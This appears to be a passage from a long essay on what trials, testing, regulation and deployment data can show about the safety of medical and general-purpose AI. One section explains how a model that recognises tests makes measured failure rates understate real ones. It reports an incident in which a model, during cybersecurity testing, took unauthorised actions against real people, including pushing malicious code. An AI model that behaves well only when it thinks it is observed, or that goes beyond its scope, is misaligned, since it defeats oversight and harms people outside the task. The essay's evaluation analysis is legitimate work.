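A modest benefit is still quite possible. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. If the true fall was only to 1.5%, the trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer, affecting 14 patients with the software and 17 without. Detecting a modest difference in these events would take more than 100,000 patients.

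The trial's review of 1,000 red alerts suggests that some of the benefit was lost when clinical officers didn't fully follow the advice. Experts rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28% of cases. There was also little room for improvement, since 98% of patients in the control group had no treatment failure.

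Officers also sometimes fail to reject harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. The management advice followed local guidelines in 99% of cases, but reviewers found an actively harmful recommendation in 115 (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 other consultations, the software's feedback removed a risk from the officer's first draft. These counts favour the software, but they don't show whether its errors or the officers' were more serious.

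*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared two care plans for each patient at two clinics in Nigeria. A health worker drafted a plan, then could revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the patient and assessed both plans without knowing which was which.

Opinions of the model's advice depended on who gave them. Abaluck and colleagues report that health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and liked the model's recommendations. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The revised plans dropped some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but added negative tests for urinary infections and anaemia.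 They did not significantly increase detection of the conditions tested for.

One plausible reason is that the model and the academic reviewers both relied on written notes. If a health worker misses a sign while examining a patient, it won't be in the notes. The experts in Kenya also judged quality from records, so care there may have improved less than the better notes suggest. We can't tell from the Nigerian study whether the model improved patients' health, because physicians went on to treat them.

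There is little other evidence on patient outcomes. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, includes 11 studies, and only five of them reported any patient-level results.

### Equal accuracy and unequal treatment

Software can be equally accurate across groups but help some more than others. The imaginary software described earlier finds 100 missed cases. If clinicians accept 90% of its correct flags, then in a city where 80% of patients get treatment in time, it helps 4.5 people on average and harms four through false alarms. In a rural area where only 40% get treatment in time, the same software, used on the same number of patients by equally good clinicians, helps 2.25 people on average and still harms four. It would pass any test for equal accuracy, but in the rural area it harms more people than it helps.

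Prediction models can make such gaps worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a group that has historically received poor care, so an accurate model predicts worse outcomes for its members than for similar patients in other groups. If doctors reserve a scarce treatment for patients with the best predicted outcomes, the group again receives poor care, and its poor outcomes appear to confirm the prediction.

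This model predicts the right outcome, unlike the American algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness, so making the model more accurate would not help. A hospital would have to look at what happens after the prediction, starting with how often patients in each group get the treatment they need.

### What a failed test can establish

Tests of the software alone can still rule a system out, with much less time and work than a trial. The Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 patients over 12 weeks, followed them up by telephone and had physicians judge each reported treatment failure. Its results appeared almost a year after enrolment ended, when GPT-4o was already an old model. A developer can run a set of written cases on a new model before any patient uses it.

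*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a model with Japanese descriptions of symptoms and found that it repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action when there were signs of danger. More reproducible answers did not solve the problem. A company could decide without an outcome trial that this model should not advise the public about emergencies.

Accuracy tests also help establish the maximum benefit of better detection. In the imaginary example, treatment prevents serious harm in one of every 12 patients treated. If the software found only 20 extra cases, it could help fewer than two people, even if clinicians accepted every correct flag and every patient got treatment. With four people harmed by false alarms, the hospital could reject the software without a trial. If it found 100 extra cases, it could help up to about eight people, and the hospital would need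 to know what happened after the software flagged them.

A failed test is less decisive when clinicians would catch the error, or when the test's format caused it, as happened with some of the emergency cases given to chatbots. The ceiling covers only benefits from finding more disease. The software in MASAI also saved radiologists' time, and a hospital short of radiologists could benefit from software that finds no extra cancers.

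## What medical regulators require and what they receive

Few authorised AI devices have public evidence that they help patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. Only three of these trials had a main endpoint that patients experience, such as death, serious illness or a return to hospital.

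Of the 34 trials, 28 had accuracy or another surrogate as their main endpoint, and 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer. Nine reported any subgroup analysis, and the most common categories were sex (five trials), age (four), and race or ethnicity (three). So even companies that ran trials rarely showed how their devices worked in particular groups.

### What the count could miss

To match devices with trials, the team used software to scan summaries on the FDA's website for registration numbers from ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry. The team also searched medical papers for the names of devices and companies combined with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". Reviewers then read the registry entries.

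This method probably misses some trials. The summaries describe the evidence a company had when it applied, so they can't include a trial that began later. The search of medical papers could find later trials only if the paper named the device. The team didn't count trials in other registries, such as the one that lists EDITH. The method also overcounts prospective trials, because the team classes four of the 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective in its own breakdown.

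Other researchers have used different rules and reached different totals. MedTech Dive reported an earlier count of 148 devices with prospective validation, 22 of them in randomised trials. That count included any test in patient care or on data collected after a study began. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers 691 devices cleared by 2023, lists only six with a randomised trial. The figure of three is therefore best read as a minimum, but no plausible correction would make it a large share of 1,357.

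Some of these devices don't need an outcome trial. If software only outlines an organ on a scan so that a doctor doesn't have to, a trial that counted deaths would waste money. The case for skipping a trial is much weaker for software that sets the order in which a doctor sees patients.

### Clearance by similarity to an older device

Most companies don't run outcome trials, because the FDA doesn't ask for them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, the usual route for devices of moderate risk. The company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, based on its intended use, technology and performance in tests. High-risk devices need clinical evidence, but only three of the 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting* went through the high-risk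 route.

Companies reported no clinical testing for 22.8% of the AI devices covered by *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, relying instead on each device's similarity to an earlier one. They reported an analysis of existing patient data for 68.6% of the devices and a formal trial for 8.6%.

Devices can also become less similar to the original over several generations. Suppose the FDA accepts a series of devices, each two percentage points less sensitive than the one before. If the first device detects 90% of cases, its fifth successor would detect 80%. Reviewers would see the decline and might object, but if nobody had tested how the first device affected patients' outcomes, the later comparisons would not provide that evidence.

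Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages of evidence. Before clearance, a company would test its device on varied stored data and report the results by demographic group. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 patients in ordinary clinics. Afterwards, it would run an outcome trial at several centres with at least 2,000 patients and planned subgroup analyses.

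The order is sensible, but 2,000 patients is too few for many outcomes. If 5% of control patients had a serious event, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the AI cut that rate to about 2.6%. In a subgroup containing a tenth of the patients, the trial would have the same chance of detecting harm only if the AI raised the rate from 5% to roughly 17%.

### What the FDA asks for

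The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers the evidence a company should submit with an AI device. It is still a draft, and its recommendations are not binding. Finalising it was a second-tier priority for the FDA in the 2026 fiscal year. On 1 October 2026, the agency made it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

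In the draft, the FDA wants companies to analyse performance across subgroups defined by patients' characteristics and by the equipment that produced the data. It also says test data should generally come from sites that did not supply the training data, because a model can learn to rely on something irrelevant. For example, doctors may place a ruler beside a mole they suspect is cancerous, and a model may learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer. If the test photographs also show rulers beside suspicious moles, the model will look more accurate than it is.

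The draft suggests that three or more sites in different parts of the United States may be enough for clinical validation. Validation at only three sites could easily miss a fault that affects a whole hospital. If one hospital in five had the fault, three hospitals chosen at random would all be free of it about half the time.

Cybersecurity requirements have a firmer legal basis. A 2022 law covers devices whose software can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Makers must provide "reasonable assurance" that these devices are secure and plan how to deal with weaknesses discovered later. The FDA's draft guidance also covers threats specific to AI, including poisoned training data and inputs crafted to deceive a model, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*.

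A company might satisfy these rules by controlling who can send images to its model, without making the model any better at handling altered images. This would block outsiders but not a dishonest clinic that is allowed to send images. Software that insurers use to approve claims probably falls outside the FDA's rules, since it is meant to decide payments, not to diagnose or treat anyone.

Monitoring is the least settled of these requirements. Manufacturers must report adverse events, but this works better for a broken pump than for software that gradually starts to miss more cancers, because a doctor may never learn that the software contributed to a particular miss. Congress has told the FDA to assess whether it needs new legal powers to monitor AI after deployment, and the agency asked for public comments on monitoring methods in September 2025.

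The FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should evaluate and monitor such devices. The law firm Katten notes that the paper does not set out what evidence companies will need. Britain is at a similar stage. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes regulators from both countries discussing rules better suited to generative AI.

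### Robustness under European law

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, developers must also protect these systems against inputs designed to cause mistakes.

An AI medical device counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Its maker then has to satisfy both laws, and the device law governs the clinical evidence. The AI Act's requirements for these devices were originally due to start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

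*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that Article 15 is too vague to test against consistently because it names no measurements and sets no thresholds. At the time, the EU had adopted only one international standard on the robustness of AI. That standard covers only neural networks and describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real system can do.

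Article 15 leaves out much of what Freiesleben and Grote think a claim of robustness must specify. Two companies could therefore test the same mammography program in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is robust, one by adding random noise to the images and the other by using images from a newer X-ray machine.

Tamponi and colleagues want general standards for shared terms and more detailed ones for particular uses. A standard for CT software, for instance, could require tests with different scanner models, patient sizes and radiation doses. They argue from the wording of the law and the standards and did not check whether assessors disagree in practice, but a company that can choose its own test has an incentive to choose an easy one.

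### Evidence for a new version

A company may replace the version of an AI used in a trial before the results appear, as happened with MASAI. American law lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make and how it will test them. The company can then make those changes without applying again, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives final guidance on these plans for AI devices.

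These plans make small improvements much easier, but their tests may measure only accuracy. A plan could, for example, allow any new version of Transpara that gives its top score to at least as many cancers in a fixed set of images as the version it replaces. In the Norwegian comparison, version 2.1 would have passed that test by a margin of 46 cancers, even though 35 cancers lost their top score.

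#### Reusing patients from an earlier trial

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes BRIDGE, a cheaper way to run a trial of a new version of a medical AI model. Its main example is Mirai, a program that predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms. In a simulated trial, Mirai flags the 5% of women at highest risk, and a randomly chosen group of them gets an extra MRI scan. The simulation assumes that an older program, ImgOnly DL, has already been through the same kind of trial.

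Both programs flag some of the same women. If a flag leads to the same care whichever program raised it, the earlier trial has already measured the effect of MRI on those women. Investigators can reuse their results and recruit new patients mainly from the women whom only Mirai flags. The effect of MRI among all the women Mirai flags is then

Δ = c × Δ_both + (1 − c) × Δ_new

where c is the share of these women whom the older program also flags, Δ_both is the effect among them, and Δ_new is the effect among the women whom only Mirai flags.

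When Nercessian and colleagues ran both programs on 130,712 real mammograms, c was 46.6%. They assumed that 2% of the women Mirai flagged would develop the kind of cancer the trial counted, and that MRI would reduce that rate by 30%. A completely new trial would need 20,392 women for 80% power. Reusing records from a finished trial would reduce that number by 9,503 and save about $2.85 million on MRI scans.

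The saving has a cost, because the old data can hide a poor result among the newly flagged women. Suppose MRI prevents six cancers per 1,000 women flagged by both programs, but only two per 1,000 women flagged by Mirai alone. The average effect would be

0.466 × 6 + 0.534 × 2 = 3.9 cancers prevented per 1,000 women

This looks respectable, although the women only the new version flags gain little. Even if MRI helped them as much as the others, the trial would have only about a 54% chance of detecting the benefit in that group alone.

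A good result would also not show that Mirai is better than the older program. If each program flags 5,000 of 100,000 women, both flag 2,330 of the same women. Switching to Mirai would therefore give an MRI to 2,670 women who would not have had one and take it away from 2,670 others. The formula leaves out the women who lose their scan. Nercessian and colleagues note that investigators can also reuse the old data to compare the two programs directly, which would include these women.

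#### When reuse is valid

BRIDGE assumes that patients with the same characteristics and the same flag would have the same average outcome in both trials. Nercessian and colleagues provide a checklist for this assumption: the two trials should enrol similar patients, measure inputs and outcomes in the same way, and offer the same care after a flag. The old results may no longer apply if, for example, more high-risk women now take a drug that prevents breast cancer or the scanners have been upgraded. If the old trial included few people from some ethnic group, the new one will have the same weakness.

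Clinicians also have to follow the software's recommendations, which is plausible when a flag automatically leads to an MRI appointment. It is much less plausible for written advice like that in the Kenyan trial, which clinical officers often didn't fully follow. Even identical scores might not be enough for mammography software, because two versions could mark different spots on the same image and lead a radiologist to different decisions.

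The overlap between programs varied widely. An older sepsis model flagged 64.8% of the patients flagged by a newer one, but only 2.5% of Mirai's flags matched those of a program trained to measure breast density. A small update would probably overlap more with its predecessor than these programs did with each other. Still, applying an old trial directly to a new version is risky, since the two versions may select largely different patients.

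#### Other ways to keep up with updates

Investigators could also use an old trial to set limits on a new version's effect, an approach that Nercessian and colleagues cite. In the simplest case, the outcome either happens or doesn't, and patients who get the same output have the same outcome. If the two versions disagree about a share d of patients, then

|T_new − T_old| ≤ d

This limit is too loose for rare outcomes. If two versions disagreed on 1% of mammograms, the formula would allow their rates of interval cancer to differ by up to 10 per 1,000 women, even though the total rate in MASAI's AI group was only 1.55 per 1,000.

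In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary trials suit AI poorly because a model may be out of date by the time the trial ends. They draw on adaptive platform trials, which keep running while investigators add new treatments and drop old ones. For AI, the treatments would be versions of the software. Each version would need a control group from the same period, since ordinary care may also improve.

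Such a trial would be expensive to keep running, and results for slow outcomes such as cancer deaths would still arrive after the software had changed. When outcomes appear quickly, even an ordinary trial can be fairly fast. Enrolment in the Kenya trial took 12 weeks.

### Whether regulators let one kind of evidence replace another

Neither the FDA nor the EU accepts a good outcome trial as a reason to skip the other tests. A company with a trial like MASAI would still face the FDA's questions about subgroups and security. In Europe it would separately have to meet the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

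Conversely, under 510(k) clearance, regulators can accept similarity to an older device and results on stored data in place of evidence about patient outcomes. This is reasonable if the software does a modest job or if earlier trials have shown that the same kind of output improves care. It is harder to defend when nobody has shown that for the device or any of the earlier ones its clearance relies on, as with computer-aided mammography.

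Monitoring after clearance can't fully make up for a missing trial. Fosset and colleagues point out that a model can stay accurate while clinicians stop acting on its alerts, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would not notice that the benefit had disappeared. Tracking deaths might reveal a change, but without a comparison group the hospital couldn't tell whether the software caused it.

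## Why outcome statistics say less about general-purpose AI

An outcome trial like MASAI is informative about future patients because four conditions roughly hold. The software has a defined intended use, so investigators know whom to enrol. They can agree on an endpoint, such as interval cancers. Failures are roughly independent, so each extra patient adds information. The software also behaves the same way when it is being tested. Radiologists may take more care when they know someone is watching, but Transpara gives a mammogram the same score whether or not the woman is in a trial.

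Medicine doesn't meet these conditions perfectly, but general-purpose AI falls much further short. In Aberdeen, a scanner upgrade shifted the scores of every woman imaged after it, and experts still disagree about how much it matters that colonoscopy AI finds more polyps.

### No fixed use and no single endpoint

A language model's average effect depends on how often people use it for each task, such as checking a contract, asking about chest pain or writing code. A medical regulator can keep the mix of uses fairly steady by authorising a device for one task, but the company behind a language model learns the mix only after release, and the mix changes as users find new things to try.

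Even if the mix were known, someone would have to weigh very different outcomes against each other. Suppose an assistant saves its users 10 million hours of office work and contributes to five deaths. Its overall effect is positive only if one death counts for less than 2 million hours of work. A trial can measure the hours and the deaths, but it can't determine how many hours of work should outweigh a death.

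Investigators can avoid both problems by testing one product in one job. The Kenyan trial used a general-purpose model, GPT-4o, but only to check clinical officers' notes. The trial's endpoint was treatment failure. Its result applies to that product in those clinics, and provides almost no evidence about how GPT-4o performs at programming, or even when a patient consults it at home.

### How long it takes to demonstrate a low failure rate

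Engineers ran into the limits of failure statistics long before language models existed, when computers began to fly aircraft. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the average time to a failure is

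10 hours / 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours

A tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be 114 years.

Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli took records of how the failure rates of six programs fell as programmers removed bugs, and assumed the trend would continue. On that assumption, just finding the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

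Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester can conclude from a perfect record. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees no failure in t₀ hours, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of running another million. A tester can be confident about the million hours only if they were already fairly confident before the test began.

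That confidence might come from the developer's past products. If all n of them met the standard, and the tester again starts with no opinion, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Even this estimate is too favorable to a company whose new model differs a lot from its old ones, because the formula assumes that every product is a draw from the same process.

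Littlewood and Strigini add that a record without failures is evidence only for the environment in which the software ran, and that each repair needs fresh evidence because it can introduce a new fault. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a major engineering standard for safety systems, also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing.

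Most uses of AI don't need the reliability of a flight computer. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their standard would take about 16 months. Language models partly fit this exception because a developer can run thousands of copies at once.

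For a language model, the slow part is checking the answers. To show that harmful answers occur less than once in a billion, the rule of three requires three billion answers with no harmful ones. A person who spent a minute on each would need about 25,000 years of full-time work. An AI judge would be much faster, but if it wrongly flagged one good answer in a thousand, people would have three million answers to review and still wouldn't know how many harmful ones it had missed.

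### Driverless cars

The same arithmetic once made road testing look hopeless. In 2016, when Google's self-driving test cars had covered little more than a million miles, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Their formula amounts to the rule of three. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to cover

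3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, since investigators would need to observe about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not prove the cars safe before the public used them.

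#### Waymo's record

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports that its cars have since driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, largely by running a taxi service. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020, a reduction of 82%. They were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers, a reduction of 95%.

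This is the strongest outcome record for any AI system outside medicine. It isn't a randomised trial, and the company compiled it, but the obvious objections don't explain the result. The human crash rate is adjusted upward because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, but without that adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%. IIHS, a non-profit funded by insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles in an earlier period (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

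The comparison includes all human drivers, even drunk and tired ones. That is the right standard for deciding whether the cars make today's streets safer, but it doesn't show that they outperform a sober, attentive driver in a new car. The measured benefit also depends on which crashes researchers count. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS counted all crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police and found a 35% reduction. The two analyses also cover different periods, which may explain part of the gap.

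Waymo's mileage doesn't satisfy the 275-million-mile test, which requires no deaths. Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. The national death rate also covers motorcycles, freeways and country roads, while Waymo's safety comparison covers only surface streets.

#### The freeway suspension

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco on 5 November 2026. Separately, a car tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Six days later, California called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.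 It had offered them in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

The suspension doesn't undermine the record on city streets, where the cars still give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo says the recent freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of injury crashes would have missed them even if it had included freeways. The three cars that drove into the same closure also seem to share one weakness, so counting them as three independent failures would be misleading.

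The record also combines many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, told Sataua that the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Changes don't always work. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier pause and corrective measures, but the cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo decides whether a new version is safe to release by testing it against set criteria, not by using the crash record.

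California could allow Waymo on city streets and ban it from freeways because the two are clearly different. Such a line would be much harder to draw for a language model, because a conversation about homework can turn into one about medication without anyone changing a setting.

### Failures that repeat

Language models now answer most simple questions correctly, so a single test can make them look more dependable than they are. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they answered all four variants correctly four times each for only 86% of the groups.

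If a model was right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be

0.97¹⁶ = 61%

The models did better than this because their errors tend to fall on the same questions each time. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, was right 97.8% of the time on one try and right at least once in four tries 97.9% of the time, so the extra tries barely helped. Across all 18 models, roughly half the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from answers that varied between tries.

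A tester who asks a general-purpose AI the same question a thousand times may learn little more than one who asks it once. If a million users ask that question, most of them may get the same wrong answer.

Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same tasks. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they rarely failed the other three. *CogGym* (2026), which compares AI models with people on published psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments. Littlewood and Strigini described this problem in programs that separate teams had written for the same task, and attributed it to some inputs being harder than others. If two models each get 3% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1 question in 1,100, but if they fail on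 the same questions, the second model catches none of the first one's errors.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so the 86% doesn't estimate how consistent these models are in everyday use. People aren't perfectly consistent either. Individuals got 91% of the original questions right, but only 86 of 136 were answered correctly by all four people who tried them. Nobody gave people the full 16-answer test, so it's unclear whether they would have beaten the best models.

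The overall figure also depends on the mix of questions. Gemini 4 Carbon gave 16 correct answers for 97.5% of the groups involving maths and step-by-step rules, but for 69.9% of those that tested vision. It is therefore much less reliable for people who mostly send it photographs than for those who mostly send it maths problems.

### Systems that can recognise a test

A mammogram doesn't show whether the woman is in a trial. A language model, however, processes all the text around its task, and its written reasoning sometimes includes the conclusion that the situation is artificial. If the model behaves differently as a result, tests are a poor guide to how it will behave in use.

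Suppose a model misbehaves in a share f of real tasks. It recognises a share r of tests and always behaves well in those, but otherwise acts as it would in use. The tester will then measure a failure rate of

(1 − r) × f

If f is 1% and r is 90%, the measured rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. Running a million tests would make the estimate very precise but would not correct this error. If r rises from 50% to 90% between versions while f stays at 1%, the measured rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, although the model is no safer.

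An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows that recognition can also work in the other direction. AISI (2026) reports that during cybersecurity tests in July 2026, models took unauthorised actions against real people unconnected to the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Nobody was harmed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people or organisations.

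AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A mistaken belief that nothing was real may have made its behaviour worse. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar but less prominent problems.

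Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such results as important evidence of a fault, even though a company might want to dismiss them because the model classified the situation as a test. This advice seems right because a model that, during a test, wrongly classifies real people as simulated could make the same mistake in actual use.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was improved training or greater awareness of being tested. Running more of the same kind of test wouldn't settle this, because either one would lower the measured failure rate.

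### What wide deployment can reveal

Popular AI systems also produce far more data than any clinical trial. A million copies running continuously would take just over a year to accumulate the 10¹⁰ hours that Butler and Finelli thought out of reach. Littlewood and Strigini cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A tester would almost certainly miss any one of those faults, but 5,000 machines running continuously would encounter it about once a year.

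A company can even run randomised trials on its users. In a trial the size of MASAI, investigators would usually miss a doubling of a complication that affects 1 in 10,000 people. If a company randomly gave 50 million users a new version and kept another 50 million on the old one, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 6% in an equally rare harm.

Ordinary use also reveals failures that nobody thought to test for. *Humanity's First Exam* began with a collection of social media posts in which users showed new models failing at simple tasks. Waymo's trouble with construction zones became apparent on real freeways, where the company's fixes also proved inadequate.

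Searching records can uncover even rarer failures. After learning that its models had broken into outside systems during misconfigured tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million internal transcripts. A first filter passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is encouraging, but an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. Claude could also miss failures in Claude's transcripts because of shared blind spots, and the transcripts came from testing and training, not from customers.

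Delay can also cause harm. Kalra, who helped calculate the 275 million miles, later contributed to research on the harm from holding back driverless cars until they are nearly perfect, described in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument is strong for cars because a crash usually involves only a few people, but it is weaker for a system in which one fault could harm millions of users before anyone corrected it.

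Scale also doesn't help if the company never learns the outcome. A crash leaves damage and a report, but a chatbot's log doesn't record what happens after the user closes the window. The Kenyan researchers had to telephone patients to find out whether treatment had failed. Even for cars, IIHS could work out a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't disclose how far their cars drive. The underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, warns that sorting crash reports by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

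Testers still need statistics because they can't require a model to be robust everywhere. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, shows why with software that reads handwritten digits. Suppose that whenever the software labels an image a 2, it must give the same label to every image within some small fixed distance. If a 2 can be turned into a 3 through a chain of realistic images, each within that distance of the last, the software must label every image in the chain a 2, including the 3. Software that can tell the digits apart must therefore break the rule somewhere. Hornischer considers a probabilistic definition of robustness more promising. To apply one to a language model, testers would need some idea of which variations its users are likely to produce, and records of real use are the obvious source.

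## What evidence could support a certificate for general-purpose AI

A certificate that simply called a language model "safe" would be worth little, because nobody could say what evidence would prove it wrong. A useful one would make narrower claims, each with its own evidence and its own grounds for withdrawal:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Evidence that doesn't | Reason to withdraw it |
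|---|---|---|---|
| It helps on average in a named use | A randomised outcome trial of that use | Exam scores, or attacks that failed | Users do no better than a comparison group without it |
| It harms no named group by more than a stated amount | Trial results for each group, with accuracy tests as an early check | A good overall average, or "no significant harm" in a small group | Greater harm appears in one of the groups |
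| It withstands misuse | Attacks by skilled testers with stated access and time | A trial in which nobody attacked it | Someone succeeds with no more access or time than the testers had |
| Severe failures are rarer than a stated rate | Many checked, independent uses like those it will meet | A list of failures that testers found by searching | More failures occur than that rate could plausibly produce |
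| The other claims still hold after an update | The same tests on both versions, and new trial results where their advice differs | A higher benchmark score | The update goes beyond limits the regulator set |

A claim that an AI is safe for a group has to state how much added harm has been ruled out, because no trial can demonstrate zero harm. Suppose 5% of a group would have some bad outcome anyway, and a regulator wants to rule out an increase of more than one percentage point. If the AI makes no difference, a trial needs about 7,500 members of that group with the AI and 7,500 without it to have an 80% chance of ruling out that increase. A company with millions of users could find that many people in most groups, but it would still have to learn what happened to them.

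A claim about misuse should specify how much effort the system withstood. A certificate might state that 20 experts spent 500 hours each, without access to the model's weights, and failed to get usable instructions for a weapon. If a student later gets such instructions from the model in an afternoon, the regulator should withdraw the certificate, even if nobody else ever tries.

A certificate that makes a claim about rare failures can also specify how many failures would trigger its suspension. If it states a rate of one severe failure in 100,000 uses, a million uses should produce no more than ten on average. At that rate, there is less than a 5% chance of seeing 16 or more, so the regulator could agree in advance to suspend the certificate at the sixteenth. If a single fault caused all 16, they would be weak evidence about the overall rate, but the fault itself would justify suspension.

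Updates to a chatbot are harder to check than updates to mammography software. With mammograms, testers can count the cases in which two versions disagree. Two versions of a chatbot almost never write the same paragraph, so testers would first have to sort the answers by recommended action, such as going to hospital now or seeing a doctor this week.

### Approving AI as if it were a medicine

Drug companies must show that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it, and several proposals would require something similar of AI companies. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) looks at how the FDA's methods could apply to foundation models, the large models that developers adapt for many different products. Carpenter (2024) counts that report as a licensing proposal and cites others, including the researcher Gary Marcus's call in Congress for an "FDA-like regulatory regime for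 AI". *Certified Safe* (2024) also favours seriously considering approval before release, but lists several things regulators should do first.

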